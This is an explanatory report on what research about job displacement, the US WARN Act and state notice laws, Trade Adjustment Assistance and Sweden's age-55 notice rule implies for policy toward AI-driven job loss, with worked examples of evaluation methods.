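# What evaluations of layoff notice and trade adjustment programs predict for AI displacement policy

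## Job loss, notice and retraining: the background

Job displacement is the loss of a job because an employer eliminates a position, a shift or a whole workplace, not because of the worker's conduct. Governments have long responded with advance notice laws, which make employers announce layoffs weeks or months before the last day of work, and with adjustment programs, which retrain and support people after the layoff. The US notice law, the WARN Act, dates from 1988. The adjustment program economists have studied most is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which served US workers who lost jobs to foreign trade until it lapsed in 2022. Both kinds of policy are topical again because AI systems do a growing range of office and knowledge work, and governments may have to respond to job losses there with measures designed largely for factory closings.

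Displacement is common even in ordinary years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 7.4 million US workers were displaced from their jobs from 2023 through 2025, 3.3 million of whom had held the job for at least three years. About two thirds of these longer-serving workers were employed again in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

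### What a lost job costs

Comparing a laid-off worker's new pay with their old pay understates the loss, because most people who keep their jobs get raises in the meantime. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) instead compared workers' earnings with what they would have earned without the layoff, and most later research has done the same. The study used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania and looked at people with six or more years of service who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by at least 30 percent.

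Workers who left such firms at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s (in 1987 dollars), about $2,800 less than people who stayed with one employer throughout. By 1986 the gap had grown to about $8,000. The increase of some $5,200 a year is the estimated loss, roughly 24 percent of their old earnings. Comparing only the leavers' own earnings before and after would have put the loss at $2,108, because it leaves out the raises that the stayers received. Across all the workers in the study, the loss five years after separation was about 25 percent.

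That figure may overstate the typical loss, because workers with so much seniority made up only about 18 percent of US displacements at the time, and the comparison group includes only people who kept the same employer through 1986. It may also be too low, because Jacobson and colleagues dropped the quarter or so of separated workers who never again had earnings in the Pennsylvania records. Some had moved away, but some were surely out of work, and including them all would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

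Laid-off workers' long-term earnings losses come mostly from lower hourly pay at later jobs. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) separates the effects of lost hours and lower hourly pay for people laid off around the Great Recession in Washington State, where employers must report hours as well as earnings. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from lost hours. After five years, these workers still earned 16 percent less than the comparison group, and lower hourly pay accounted for about 70 percent of that gap. Only 17 percent of the drop in hourly pay came from moving to lower-paying companies. More than half came from losing a job with an employer that suited the worker's skills unusually well. The rest covers factors such as lost seniority and the stigma of a layoff.

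The Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024), which follows US workers displaced between 1989 and 2019, finds that the earnings gap after ten years is 36 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and 18 percent for people without one. Graduates are less likely to lose a job, but their figure is more relevant to AI, a technology aimed at office work.

The jobless spell still matters, but more for the lower earnings that tend to follow it than for the wages missed during it. In *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) grouped workers by how long they went without a job after leaving a shrinking firm. Those who started a new job in the same quarter had, on average, no lasting loss. Six years later, those who started in the next quarter were still earning over $1,000 a quarter less, and those who went a year or more without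 work were over $3,000 a quarter behind. These spells were not randomly assigned, and workers with better prospects may both find jobs sooner and earn more in them. But the same pattern appeared among people leaving the same firm, and in both strong and weak labor markets, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Long spells without work are more common in recessions, which helps explain why the earnings loss depends so much on when a layoff happens. Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated that men lost 1.4 years of previous earnings over their lifetimes when they were laid off in a healthy labor market. *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2021) reports that, in their comparison, losses were twice as large when unemployment was above 8 percent as when it was below 6 percent.

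These figures are all averages, and they may describe few workers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, followed everyone who lost a job in a West German firm closure between 2000 and 2005. The most typical loss over five years was about three months of earlier pay. Roughly a quarter of the workers gained, while a minority suffered catastrophic losses that made the average loss larger. Workers from the same firm, in the same role and of similar age and education, often fared very differently, so nobody could have identified in advance those who would need the most help.

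### The tools and how each should help

Advance notice lets people look for work while they are still being paid. Workers who find a new job before their last day spend little or no time unemployed, and the results on length of unemployment suggest that this could protect their pay for years. Notice also gives employment offices time to reach workers before they leave. It cannot help if workers do not use the time or if no suitable jobs are open.

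Severance is money an employer pays a worker when a job ends, sometimes in place of notice. It replaces lost income and may let the worker turn down a poor offer. Unlike notice, it doesn't help the worker start looking for a new job earlier.

Unemployment insurance (UI) replaces part of workers' lost earnings while they look for a new job. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that it offset about half of displaced workers' losses during the roughly six months they could usually collect it. The payments stop when a worker takes a new job, even a badly paid one, and most of the loss comes after that.

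Retraining is supposed to close the pay gap by giving workers skills that another employer will pay for. Jacobson and colleagues considered a worker whose annual earnings fall from $30,000 to $25,000. At a 7 percent return, about what ordinary schooling yields, winning back the $5,000 a year would take an investment of $5,000 divided by 0.07, or a little over $70,000. That might cover 20 months of training, with about $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost wages. Typical public programs spent around $3,000 per person. An earnings gain of 2 or 3 percent would be a respectable result for that amount, but it would not make up a loss of 20 percent.

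Wage insurance pays a worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one for a limited time. If a scheme covers half the difference, a worker whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would get $5,000 a year. Unemployment insurance does not cover this drop in pay. Because wage insurance payments begin only when the worker takes a job, they also make lower-paid offers more attractive and so may shorten the job search.

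### Why plain comparisons mislead

Comparing people who got help with people who did not can give a misleading picture of whether these tools work. Firms choose whom to warn and workers choose whether to train, and the reasons for those choices often affect later earnings too. Economists call the resulting error selection bias.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 200 people lose their jobs. Without help, the 100 with good prospects would each earn $50,000 next year, and the 100 with poor prospects would each earn $30,000. Training would raise anyone's earnings by $2,000. Most people with good prospects skip it because they find work quickly, while most people with poor prospects enroll.

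| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Good prospects | 25 people earning $52,000 | 75 people earning $50,000 |
| Poor prospects | 75 people earning $32,000 | 25 people earning $30,000 |
| Average | $37,000 | $45,000 |

The trained group earns $8,000 less, so the program looks harmful even though it helped everyone in it. If instead 75 of the people with good prospects enrolled and only 25 of the others did, the trained group would average $47,000 and the untrained group $35,000, and the same program would appear to raise earnings by $12,000 a year.

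About 45 percent of the long-tenured workers in the government's latest survey had received written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically detectable difference in reemployment between them and the rest. This does not show that notice is useless, because workers who received it often lost their jobs in different circumstances from those who did not. Employers gave notice to about 58 percent of workers whose plant or company closed or moved, but to only 32 percent of those let go for lack of work, and a closing can put many people with similar skills on the local job market at once. The Bureau did compare workers within each of these causes, but even then, a firm that plans a layoff months ahead differs from one that has just lost its main customer. The reemployment figure also reflects only whether a person had a job in January 2026, so it counts someone who found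 work in two weeks the same as someone who took ten months.

The cleanest remedy is random assignment. In Buffalo in the 1980s, officials used a lottery to fill some places in a program for displaced workers. Jacobson and colleagues report that the offer of a place raised average earnings by 65 percent in the first six months after the program. But only 18 percent of participants had classroom training as their main activity, and most of the others got help with job search, so the result shows the effect of the program as a whole and is weak evidence about retraining. Such experiments are rare, and most of the evidence comes from three substitutes for random assignment.

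A matched comparison pairs each participant with a non-participant who has similar recorded traits, such as age, schooling and past earnings. In the table above, comparing across each row recovers the true $2,000 in both rows. The method works only if the records capture whatever led people to participate. Among 65,000 displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson and colleagues found that the 15 percent or so who completed a community college course were better educated than the others but had earned no more before the layoff. Matching on schooling alone would therefore have paired unlike people. The German results are a further reason for caution, because recorded traits account for only a small part of who does well after a layoff, and workers may know things about their own prospects that the records don't show.

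Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of an eligibility cutoff. If a rule gives longer notice to everyone who has turned 55, workers laid off just after that birthday should closely resemble those laid off just before it, so the rule probably caused any sudden jump in outcomes at 55. The design fails if something else also changes at 55, such as access to a pension, or if employers time layoffs to avoid the longer notice. The estimate applies to people near the cutoff and may poorly predict how longer notice would affect a 30-year-old.

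An instrumental variable is a source of near-random variation in who gets the treatment. Some officials are more lenient than others, which can provide such variation. Suppose an office hands each application for aid to whichever official is free, and one official approves 70 of every 100 while another approves 50. Applicants do not choose their official, so the two groups should be alike. If the lenient official's applicants later earn $400 more on average, and the 20 extra approvals per 100 are the only cause, then each extra approval raised earnings by $400 divided by 0.20, or $2,000. The calculation would be wrong if the lenient official also worked faster or gave better advice. The result applies to borderline applicants, whose approval depended on which official they drew, and not to clear cases that both officials would have approved.

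Any of these designs can still produce an inconclusive estimate if the sample is too small. A 1993 evaluation of TAA estimated a gain that was large relative to the program's cost, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true gain could have been zero or $3,000 a year. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that the study would have needed about 16 times as many people to detect a gain of $500, which would still have been a respectable return.

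### Recipients, reach and transfer

Even a perfect estimate of this kind shows only whether a measure helped the people who received it, not how many of the affected workers received it. A program that raises recipients' earnings by $1,000 a year and reaches eight in ten displaced workers adds more per displaced worker, $800 on average, than one that raises earnings by $5,000 but reaches only one in ten, which adds $500. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA may have helped its recipients more than critics believed and yet failed as a policy because it missed so many of the workers it was meant for.

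Results from one place, time or cause of job loss may not carry over to another, including job loss caused by AI. Country alone can make a large difference. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied one method to records from seven European countries and found earnings losses three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden. Much of the gap arose because laid-off workers in the southern countries were less likely to find any job. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, about 20 percent of them were still without one after five years, against about 5 percent in Sweden and Denmark. A notice period may therefore do little where few employers are hiring, even if it has worked well elsewhere.

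A program's effects can also change with its size. In Washington State, a year's worth of community college credits raised displaced workers' earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women, but these workers had chosen to enroll, presumably because they expected to benefit. Jacobson and colleagues warned that a much larger subsidy would draw in workers who expect less from training, and that these workers would gain less and possibly end up worse off.

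## The US layoff-notice law and what it did for workers

Members of Congress first proposed a layoff-notice law in 1973, but Congress did not pass the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act, until 1988. It took effect in February 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2013), Congress has since changed little in the law except its terminology.

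### What the law requires

The act covers employers outside government that have at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and people hired in the past six months. They must give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or a mass layoff. The notice goes to the affected workers or their union, to the state office that arranges help for displaced workers, and to the local government.

A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of an operating unit within it, in which at least 50 workers lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is a job cut without a shutdown. It requires notice if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or if 50 to 499 do and they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. The one-third rule exempts some very large layoffs. *Dislocated Workers* (Morra 1993), Senate testimony from the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes a manufacturer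 that owed no notice when it laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers, because they made up only 28 percent of the workforce.

Under these definitions, whether office workers are owed notice can depend on how the cuts are spread across departments, sites and time. An employer that shuts a whole department of 50 people may have closed an operating unit, in which case it owes notice whatever the size of the office. If it cuts 50 people across many departments of a 400-person office, it owes none. The law does not combine job losses at different sites, so a company can cut 40 people at each of ten offices without notice. It does combine small layoffs at one site within 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

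Employers may give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. A failing company may delay announcing a closing if it is seeking money or orders that could save the site and believes the news would keep it from getting them. The other two exceptions cover natural disasters and business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. An employer that relies on an exception must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice was late.

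No government agency enforces the act. Workers, their unions or local governments must sue in federal court, and the court cannot stop the layoff. An employer that loses owes each worker back pay and benefits for the missing days of notice, up to 60. Most of the appeals courts that had ruled by 2003 counted only working days, which lowers the maximum to about 42 days' pay. The employer may also owe the local government up to $500 a day, but not if it pays the workers within three weeks. An employer that gives no notice therefore risks little more than the wages it would have paid during the notice period, and only if somebody sues. Lawyers told the GAO that workers hesitated to sue because of the expense, and Morra knew of only 66 lawsuits by the end of 1992.

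Some states have added laws of their own. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, list seven that states adopted between 2003 and 2019:

| Law | Days of notice | Smallest employer covered | Drops the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | 60 | 100 employees | No |
| California | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| Illinois | 60 | 75 | No |
| Iowa | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| New Hampshire | 60 | 100 | No |
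| New Jersey | 60 (90 since 2023) | 100 | No |
| New York | 90 | 50 | No |
| Vermont | 30 | 50 | Yes |

Iowa and Vermont require shorter notice, but their laws cover workers whom the federal law leaves out. Larger employers in both states must still give the federal 60 days.

### What notice did when employers chose to give it

Most of the early US research concerns notice that employers gave voluntarily. Economists relied on the Displaced Worker Survey, which the government runs every two years. The 1984 and 1986 rounds did not distinguish a formal letter from a general expectation of layoffs or record how far ahead the warning came. The government added questions about written notice and its length in 1988.

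Despite these limits, the studies broadly agreed that notice helped some workers avoid any time out of work but did little to shorten unemployment for the rest, according to *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Most studies found no effect on later pay.

The weak result for people who became unemployed may also arise partly because notice changes who becomes unemployed. Suppose that without notice, five workers would be out of work for 1, 3, 8, 12 and 16 weeks, an average of 8. With notice, the first two go straight to new jobs, and the other three are out of work for as long as before. The average spell among the unemployed rises to 12 weeks, although nobody is worse off. A study that looks only at people who became unemployed will miss the benefit to the first two workers and may even find harm.

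Researchers agreed less on who gained. Addison and Portugal (1992) used the improved 1988 survey and found that written notice helped mainly white-collar workers. Ruhm (1992) used the same survey and found larger gains among women, nonwhite workers and household heads in areas of high unemployment. Neither study could fully separate the effect of notice from employers' reasons for giving it.

Canadian law requires notice of many layoffs, which helps researchers avoid part of the selection problem. Friesen (1997) compared workers covered by these laws with workers who were not, and found that the covered group got new jobs sooner. The laws on group layoffs shortened unemployment after plant closings in particular. This comparison is less affected by which employers are generous, though covered and uncovered workers may still differ in other ways. Jones and Kuhn (1995) linked data on displaced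 workers to data on the firms that let them go, which helps separate the effect of notice from the firm's circumstances. Malik and Rabier consider this a more direct answer to the selection problem than the US surveys allowed, but caution that the results may not apply under US institutions. Research on Sweden, where some workers have a right to much longer notice, also finds less time out of work, and better-paid new jobs.

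### Whether the law produced more notice

For years, economists thought the WARN Act had changed little. Addison and Blackburn (1994) found that the share of displaced workers who received at least 30 days' written notice did not rise in the act's first three years, 1989 to 1991.

The rise came just after their data ended. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) repeated the exercise with about 45,000 displaced workers from surveys up to 2022. The share with at least 30 days' written notice went from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993, and it has stayed near the higher level. (The 45 percent in the latest government figures is higher because it covers only workers with at least three years in the job and counts written notice of any length.)

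The delay plausibly occurred because many employers did not understand the rules and had little reason to expect enforcement. A third of the employers in an early GAO survey were unaware of the rules or unsure what they required, and workers filed few lawsuits until the number began to climb in 1991. The increase in notice appeared in every region at about the same time, which the Cleveland Fed takes as support for a federal cause. That evidence is only suggestive, because another nationwide change, such as a shift in the kinds of layoffs after the 1990–1991 recession, could have produced the same pattern. But the GAO, using employers' filings instead of workers' memories, also found that notice was more common than before the act.

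The law probably more than doubled the share of displaced workers who got a month's warning, but about four in five still did not get one.

### How much job loss the law reaches

Most large layoffs fall outside the act. In 2001, 8,350 closings and layoffs each led at least 50 people to claim unemployment benefits. GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) estimated that the act required notice for 24 percent of them. The share was 82 percent for closings but only 13 percent for layoffs. The one-third rule alone exempted layoffs that affected about 415,000 workers.

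Compliance was also poor. About 24 of every 100 large closings and layoffs seemed to require notice, and employers gave it in only about 9 of those 24, an estimated 36 percent. About a third of all notices came late, some of them after the layoff. In 1990, Morra had also found no notice on file for 54 percent of the closings that appeared to fall under the act.

These figures probably understate how many workers had some warning. Employers filed 5,349 notices in 2001, more than the 1,974 events that seemed to require them, and the GAO could match only 717 notices to such events. Many of the others must have concerned exempt layoffs, but the matching may have missed some notices for layoffs that weren't exempt. The data also include a layoff only if at least 50 people claimed benefits within five weeks, so a layoff could be left out if notice helped most workers find new jobs beforehand.

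Instead of giving notice, some employers paid wages for the notice period or offered severance in return for a signed waiver of the worker's rights under the act. These workers get money but no early start on their job search, and the state office often learns of the layoff too late to visit the workplace. Employers told the GAO that they feared early departures and sabotage. Of 23 employers surveyed, 17 had some workers resign early, but only two called this a hardship and only two reported sabotage. In the larger survey behind the 1993 testimony, 47 percent of employers believed that notice had helped their workers find jobs sooner, while 29 percent reported lower productivity. Both surveys covered only employers that had given notice, and those that feared it most may not have given it.

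Fallick and colleagues at the Cleveland Fed and the Census Bureau collected about 80,000 WARN notices from 33 states. They estimate that such notices cover an even smaller share of all job loss, about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges. The share is low because most people lose their jobs in groups too small to trigger the law. Employer size cannot explain it, because firms with at least 100 workers account for 60 to 65 percent of employment.

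The 1.5 percent is consistent with the 20 percent in the worker survey because the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 percent is a share of layoffs and discharges, which include firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, while the survey covers only displacement. The survey also counts written notice that no law requires. The 1.5 percent is the better measure of the WARN Act's reach, though it probably understates the act's share of displacement.

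Employers do not always cut as many jobs as they announce. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) links notices to payroll records in five large states without notice laws of their own. It compares the number of announced layoffs with the largest fall in employment at the site over the next six months. About half of the declines came close to the announced number or exceeded it, but many fell well short. Some of the shortfall may reflect new hiring at the same site or later cuts. Still, some workers who receive a notice will keep their jobs if they stay, and a few may leave a good job needlessly.

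### The state laws as a test

The federal act took effect in every state at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. State laws took effect at different times, and Malik and Rabier used those differences to estimate what mandatory notice does for workers. They kept 17,086 of the 49,269 displaced workers in the survey, dropping government workers and people in states with older or weaker notice rules, among others. They also excluded people who had moved since losing their jobs, because the survey records only where a person lives now. That was hard to avoid, but it removes anyone who used the notice period to find work in another place and moved there.

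In states that adopted a layoff-notice law, the share of displaced workers who received more than 30 days' written notice rose from 29.2 to 32.3 percent. Malik and Rabier attribute an increase of 4.1 percentage points to the laws after adjusting for occupation, worker traits, local conditions and national trends. The estimated increase was 6.8 points in states where the law covered employers with fewer than 75 workers, but the difference from the other states could be due to chance.

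The Cleveland Fed found no convincing increase in notice when such laws took effect in three large states. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Cleveland Fed's economists plotted each state separately, and the survey reaches too few displaced workers in any one state to reveal a change of 4 points. The economists also note that the state laws widened coverage only modestly. Lengthening the notice period did have a visible effect. When New York raised its requirement from 60 to 90 days in 2009, the median notice in employers' filings rose from close to 60 days to close to 90, while there was no such change in Illinois, which kept 60 days.

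The effect of the extra notice on workers is harder to estimate. Malik and Rabier first used the state laws as an instrumental variable, assuming that the laws affected workers' job prospects only through notice. They estimated that lengthy notice cut the chance of being out of work for more than a week by 79 percentage points, a result they call implausible. That estimate implies a fall of about 3 points in joblessness, all of it attributed to the 4 workers in every 100 who received lengthy notice because of the laws.

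The laws changed notice too little to estimate its effect reliably. The calculation here divides by 0.041, which multiplies any error by 24, compared with five in the earlier example of lenient and strict officials, where it divided by 0.20. If something else in those states, such as a slightly better job market, had lowered joblessness by one percentage point, the estimated effect of notice would be off by 24 points. Economists call this problem a weak instrument. By the usual rule of thumb, the F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, should be at least 10, but here it ranged from 1.5 to 7.4.

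Malik and Rabier therefore gave more weight to the kinds of workers whose notice seems to have depended on the law, and compared those with and without notice. By this estimate, lengthy notice reduced the chance of any jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points and of a spell longer than a week by 6.0 points. They summarize the reduction as 4 to 7 points. About 80 percent of the displaced workers in the sample were out of work for more than a week, so roughly three in four would be out of work that long even with notice.

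These estimates are believable in size, but they may depend less on the state laws than the method suggests. An ordinary comparison of workers with and without lengthy notice, adjusted for recorded traits, gives almost the same estimate, 4.9 points. The standard error drops from 47 points to 2, although both methods use the same seven laws. Much of that precision probably comes from comparing workers whom employers chose to warn with those they did not. This brings back the selection problem, because workers with notice had been in their jobs longer and had earned more.

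The samples give another reason to doubt the estimates. For states that adopted a law but kept the one-third rule, most of the estimates include only workers who lost their jobs in plant closings, while for the comparison states they include workers from every kind of layoff. Employers give notice of closings more often than of other layoffs, with or without a state law, and workers may fare differently after closings. Malik and Rabier, however, estimated closings and mass layoffs separately and found that the effect came mainly from mass layoffs.

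Workers with lengthy notice were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have a job when surveyed, one to three years after the layoff. Lengthy notice had no clear effect on weeks of unemployment or on pay. The estimated pay gain was about 7 percent, but the margin of error included zero, so the study is too imprecise to show whether avoiding a jobless spell protected these workers' earnings.

### Less-educated and more-educated workers

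The gains appear to be largest for workers with no more than a high school education. Lengthy notice reduced their chance of being out of work for more than a week by 9.2 percentage points, an estimate just short of statistical significance. For people with at least some college, the reduction was 3.9 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Many of the office workers whom AI may displace belong to this more educated group, but the estimate does not establish that notice will do little for them.

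The data do not support such a firm conclusion. For the more educated workers, the estimate is consistent with anything from a reduction of about 11 points to an increase of about 3. The gap between the two groups is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Addison and Portugal (1992) found instead that notice helped mainly white-collar workers. Malik and Rabier suggest that voluntary notice goes mostly to workers who are already well placed, while a legal requirement extends it to others. That would explain who gets notice, but not why office workers who get it would benefit less.

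Results for small groups have also changed between versions of this research. The American Economic Association's *The Effects of Advance Layoff Notice* (2024), which summarizes Malik's earlier paper, reported that notice raised women's chance of re-employment by 7 percentage points but did not raise men's. The 2025 paper finds no such difference in joblessness, a related measure. It estimates that notice reduced joblessness by 7.4 points for women and 4.9 points for men, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

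Even if the main estimate is right, the state laws had a small effect on displaced workers as a whole. In the states that adopted a law, about 41 more of every 1,000 displaced workers received lengthy notice. If notice reduced each one's chance of being out of work for more than a week by 6 percentage points, two or three of the 1,000 avoided a spell that long. A law that covered more layoffs could do much more, provided that notice helped the additional workers as much.

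The federal act's effect on workers' jobs and pay remains largely unknown. Fallick and colleagues plan to study it by comparing workers on either side of the act's thresholds, such as 50 job losses or a third of the workforce. The comparison will be complicated because some employers give notice when they don't have to and others fail to give it when they must. Lawyers also told the GAO that some employers arrange layoffs to stay under the limits. In a January 2024 presentation, the team still listed worker outcomes as future work. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the project, cited only that presentation of the work in August 2026, so the results on workers appear to be unpublished.

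## Sweden's longer notice for white-collar workers over 55

Collective agreements in Sweden change notice far more than the US state laws, which changed it too little for economists to measure its effects well. Under many of these agreements, a white-collar worker with ten years of service can claim six extra months of notice if notified of a layoff after turning 55. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues used this rule to measure how longer notice affects workers and what it costs employers.

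### Notice, severance or delay

An employer usually knows about a layoff before the worker does. In a model by Cederlöf and colleagues, the employer learns that a worker's output will soon fall so far that the job should end. A worker who is told right away can look for another job while still on the payroll, but will spend time searching and may put less effort into the old job. If the worker normally produces *y* and notice lowers that by a share *α*, the employer loses *αy*. Notice raises the worker's expected future income by *σ*.

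In the model, no employer gives notice unless the law requires it, because the employer would bear the whole cost and the worker would get the whole benefit. This is wasteful whenever the worker would gain more than the employer would lose (*σ* > *αy*). In principle, workers could accept slightly lower pay in exchange for notice when they take a job, but the model assumes that something stops them. One possible reason is that people overestimate how secure their jobs are, though the study has no direct evidence of this.

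A notice law leaves the employer with three options. It can give notice, at a cost of *αy*. It can withhold notice and pay severance that makes up for what the worker loses, at a cost of *σ*. Or it can delay the layoff and keep the worker on after the job has stopped being worthwhile. If the wage *w* is fixed and the worker's output falls by a share *z*, delay costs *w* − (1 − *z*)*y*, the gap between the worker's pay and what the worker still produces. The employer picks whichever option is cheapest, as in these invented cases:

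| | Employer's loss from notice (*αy*) | Worker's gain from notice (*σ*) | Cost of delay | Employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | Notice |
| Sales manager | $2,500 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Severance of $1,000 |
| Engineer | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 | Delay |

The accountant gains more from notice than the employer loses, so the law leads the employer to give notice, which raises their combined income by $1,500. The sales manager's notice would cost the employer more than it is worth to the manager, so the employer pays $1,000 in severance instead and total output stays the same. The law does harm in the engineer's case, because the engineer stays in the job when they could expect to produce more elsewhere. As long as employers and workers can agree on severance, the only waste the law causes in this model is the delay in moving workers to more productive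 jobs.

Such agreements may be rare in practice. French law lets an employer and a worker end a job by mutual agreement, which cuts red tape, rules out a lawsuit and keeps the worker eligible for unemployment benefits. According to *Do Firms and Workers Bargain During Dismissals?*, only 11 percent of dismissals in France are handled this way, although both sides could gain a lot. Personnel directors named hostility between the parties as one obstacle. In Sweden, unions usually negotiate layoff terms for their members, which probably makes a deal easier to reach.

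### The age-55 rule and the data

Swedish law requires one month's notice for people with less than two years in the job, rising to six months for people with at least ten. The extra six months for workers over 55 are added to this. Neither the law nor the agreements require severance, though a worker may accept a package that includes it in exchange for shorter notice.

An employer that plans to lay off at least five people at one site within three months must report this to the public employment service and later submit a list of the workers and the date each job will end. Cederlöf and colleagues linked these lists for 2005 to 2016 to records of earnings, wages and employment. Their main sample contains 10,275 private-sector white-collar workers aged 52 to 58, from 4,158 layoffs. It excludes bankruptcies because the agreements do not apply to them.

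The study uses a regression discontinuity design with the cutoff at the 55th birthday. Layoffs were not unusually common just below 55, so employers do not seem to have given notice early to avoid the longer period. Workers on either side of the cutoff also had similar schooling, earnings and time in the job.

Workers just over 55 received 2.6 months more notice than those just under 55, who averaged 6.7 months. The increase was smaller than six months partly because many workers lacked the required ten years of service; the average was about eight. Some workers under 55 had also bargained for longer notice than the rules gave them, and some over 55 had traded notice for money.

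The 2.6-month estimate assumes that notice changes with age along a straight line on each side of the cutoff. Allowing the line to curve lowers the estimated jump to about 1.5 months. The *Online Appendix for "Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search and Efficiency"* (2024) attributes this drop to errors in the recorded notice dates, which put people on the wrong side of the cutoff and blur the jump. Workers recorded as one month short of 55 had almost the same mix of notice periods as workers recorded as one month past it, which suggests that many dates are wrong by two months or more. Excluding everyone within three months of their 55th birthday gives a jump of 97 days, or about 3.2 months. The explanation fits this pattern well, but the size of the jump is still less certain than its small standard error implies, which also makes every estimate of the effect of one month of notice less certain.

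### What longer notice did for workers

In the two years after receiving notice, workers just over the age cutoff spent 1.3 months more with their old employer than workers just under it. They also spent 1.2 months less out of work than the younger group, which averaged 6.8 months. Both groups spent about the same amount of time in new jobs.

The extra notice therefore replaced months without a job with paid months in the old one, almost one for one, but did not help people find work sooner. More generous unemployment benefits usually do worse, since they tend to delay the next job. Workers used only about half of the extra notice, because many left for a new job before their last day. Among people who found a new job within two years, the share who moved straight into it rose from about 57 to 64 percent.

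Workers over the cutoff also earned starting wages 2.9 percent higher in their first new jobs than workers under it, with a margin of error that runs from just above zero to almost 6 percent. In a smaller sample with more precise dates, pay fell by 9.3 percent when workers under 55 changed jobs and by 6.1 percent when workers over 55 did.

About nine tenths of the 3.2-point gain came from people who moved from one job to the next without a break. Among those who did so within six months, longer notice raised the new wage by 4.5 percent. About 64 percent of workers with longer notice moved directly, so they account for about 2.9 points of the gain (0.64 × 4.5). This breakdown is rough because the 4.5 percent estimate comes from only 749 people and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

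The wage advantage was no longer visible after 24 months, because the workers with shorter notice had caught up. Two years after notice, annual earnings were also about the same on both sides of the cutoff, and roughly 26 percent lower than before the layoff. The Swedish evidence shows no lasting benefit, although Fallick and colleagues' US results had raised the hope that notice could protect a worker's pay for years by preventing a jobless spell. The Swedish evidence comes closer to an experiment, but it does not rule out a lasting benefit, because the rule led only about 7 or 8 more workers in every 100 to move directly to a new job. Even a large permanent gain for so few people would hardly show in the average.

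Over the first two calendar years after notice, the right to longer notice was worth 1.6 months' pay per worker:

| Source of the gain | Share | Months of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Less time out of work | 59% | 0.94 |
| More severance | 27% | 0.43 |
| Higher wages in the new job | 14% | 0.22 |

Most of what workers gained was pay for months in which they would otherwise have had no job. More time in the new, lower-paid job would reduce the total, but this effect was close to zero.

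### Notice compared with severance

Severance rose by about 17,000 kronor at the cutoff, or roughly half a month's wage. Swedish tax records do not list severance separately, so Cederlöf and colleagues estimated it by subtracting normal pay for the months worked from a worker's total earnings from the old employer in the final year. Their estimates closely match what employers reported in a separate survey.

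This extra money supports the model, in which some employers pay to avoid giving notice, but not every employer could afford to. Firms with plenty of cash and similar assets paid workers over the cutoff about one extra month's wage, while the other firms, about 65 percent of the total, paid little or nothing extra. Some of those other firms may have given notice even though it cost them more than it was worth to the worker.

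Workers over 55 got both longer notice and more severance, so the age rule alone cannot show which of the two helped them. To separate the effects, the economists also compared workers under 55 across layoffs. Unions negotiate for everyone in a layoff, and these younger workers received more severance when a larger share of their laid-off colleagues was over 55, while their notice hardly changed. This comparison gives the effect of extra severance, and subtracting that effect from the total change at age 55 leaves the effect of notice.

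| | One more month of notice | About one month's pay in severance |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of work | 0.6 months less | 1.5 months more |
| Time until the next job | No clear change | About 1 month more |
| Wage in the new job | 1.7% higher | No clear change |

Workers keep severance whether or not they find a new job, so they can put off their search or take longer over it. In Sweden, the extra time did not lead to better-paid jobs.

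The direction of these results is more reliable than the size of the severance effect. The two sources of variation predict severance only weakly, with an F-statistic of 8, just under the usual minimum of 10. The effect is also far larger than in earlier research. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found that severance worth two months' pay lengthened time out of work by only ten days. Another concern is that a layoff with many older workers may reflect a declining trade, in which anyone would struggle to find a job. But workers' earlier earnings did not vary with the share of older colleagues, and the estimates adjust for industry and the age of the firm's workforce.

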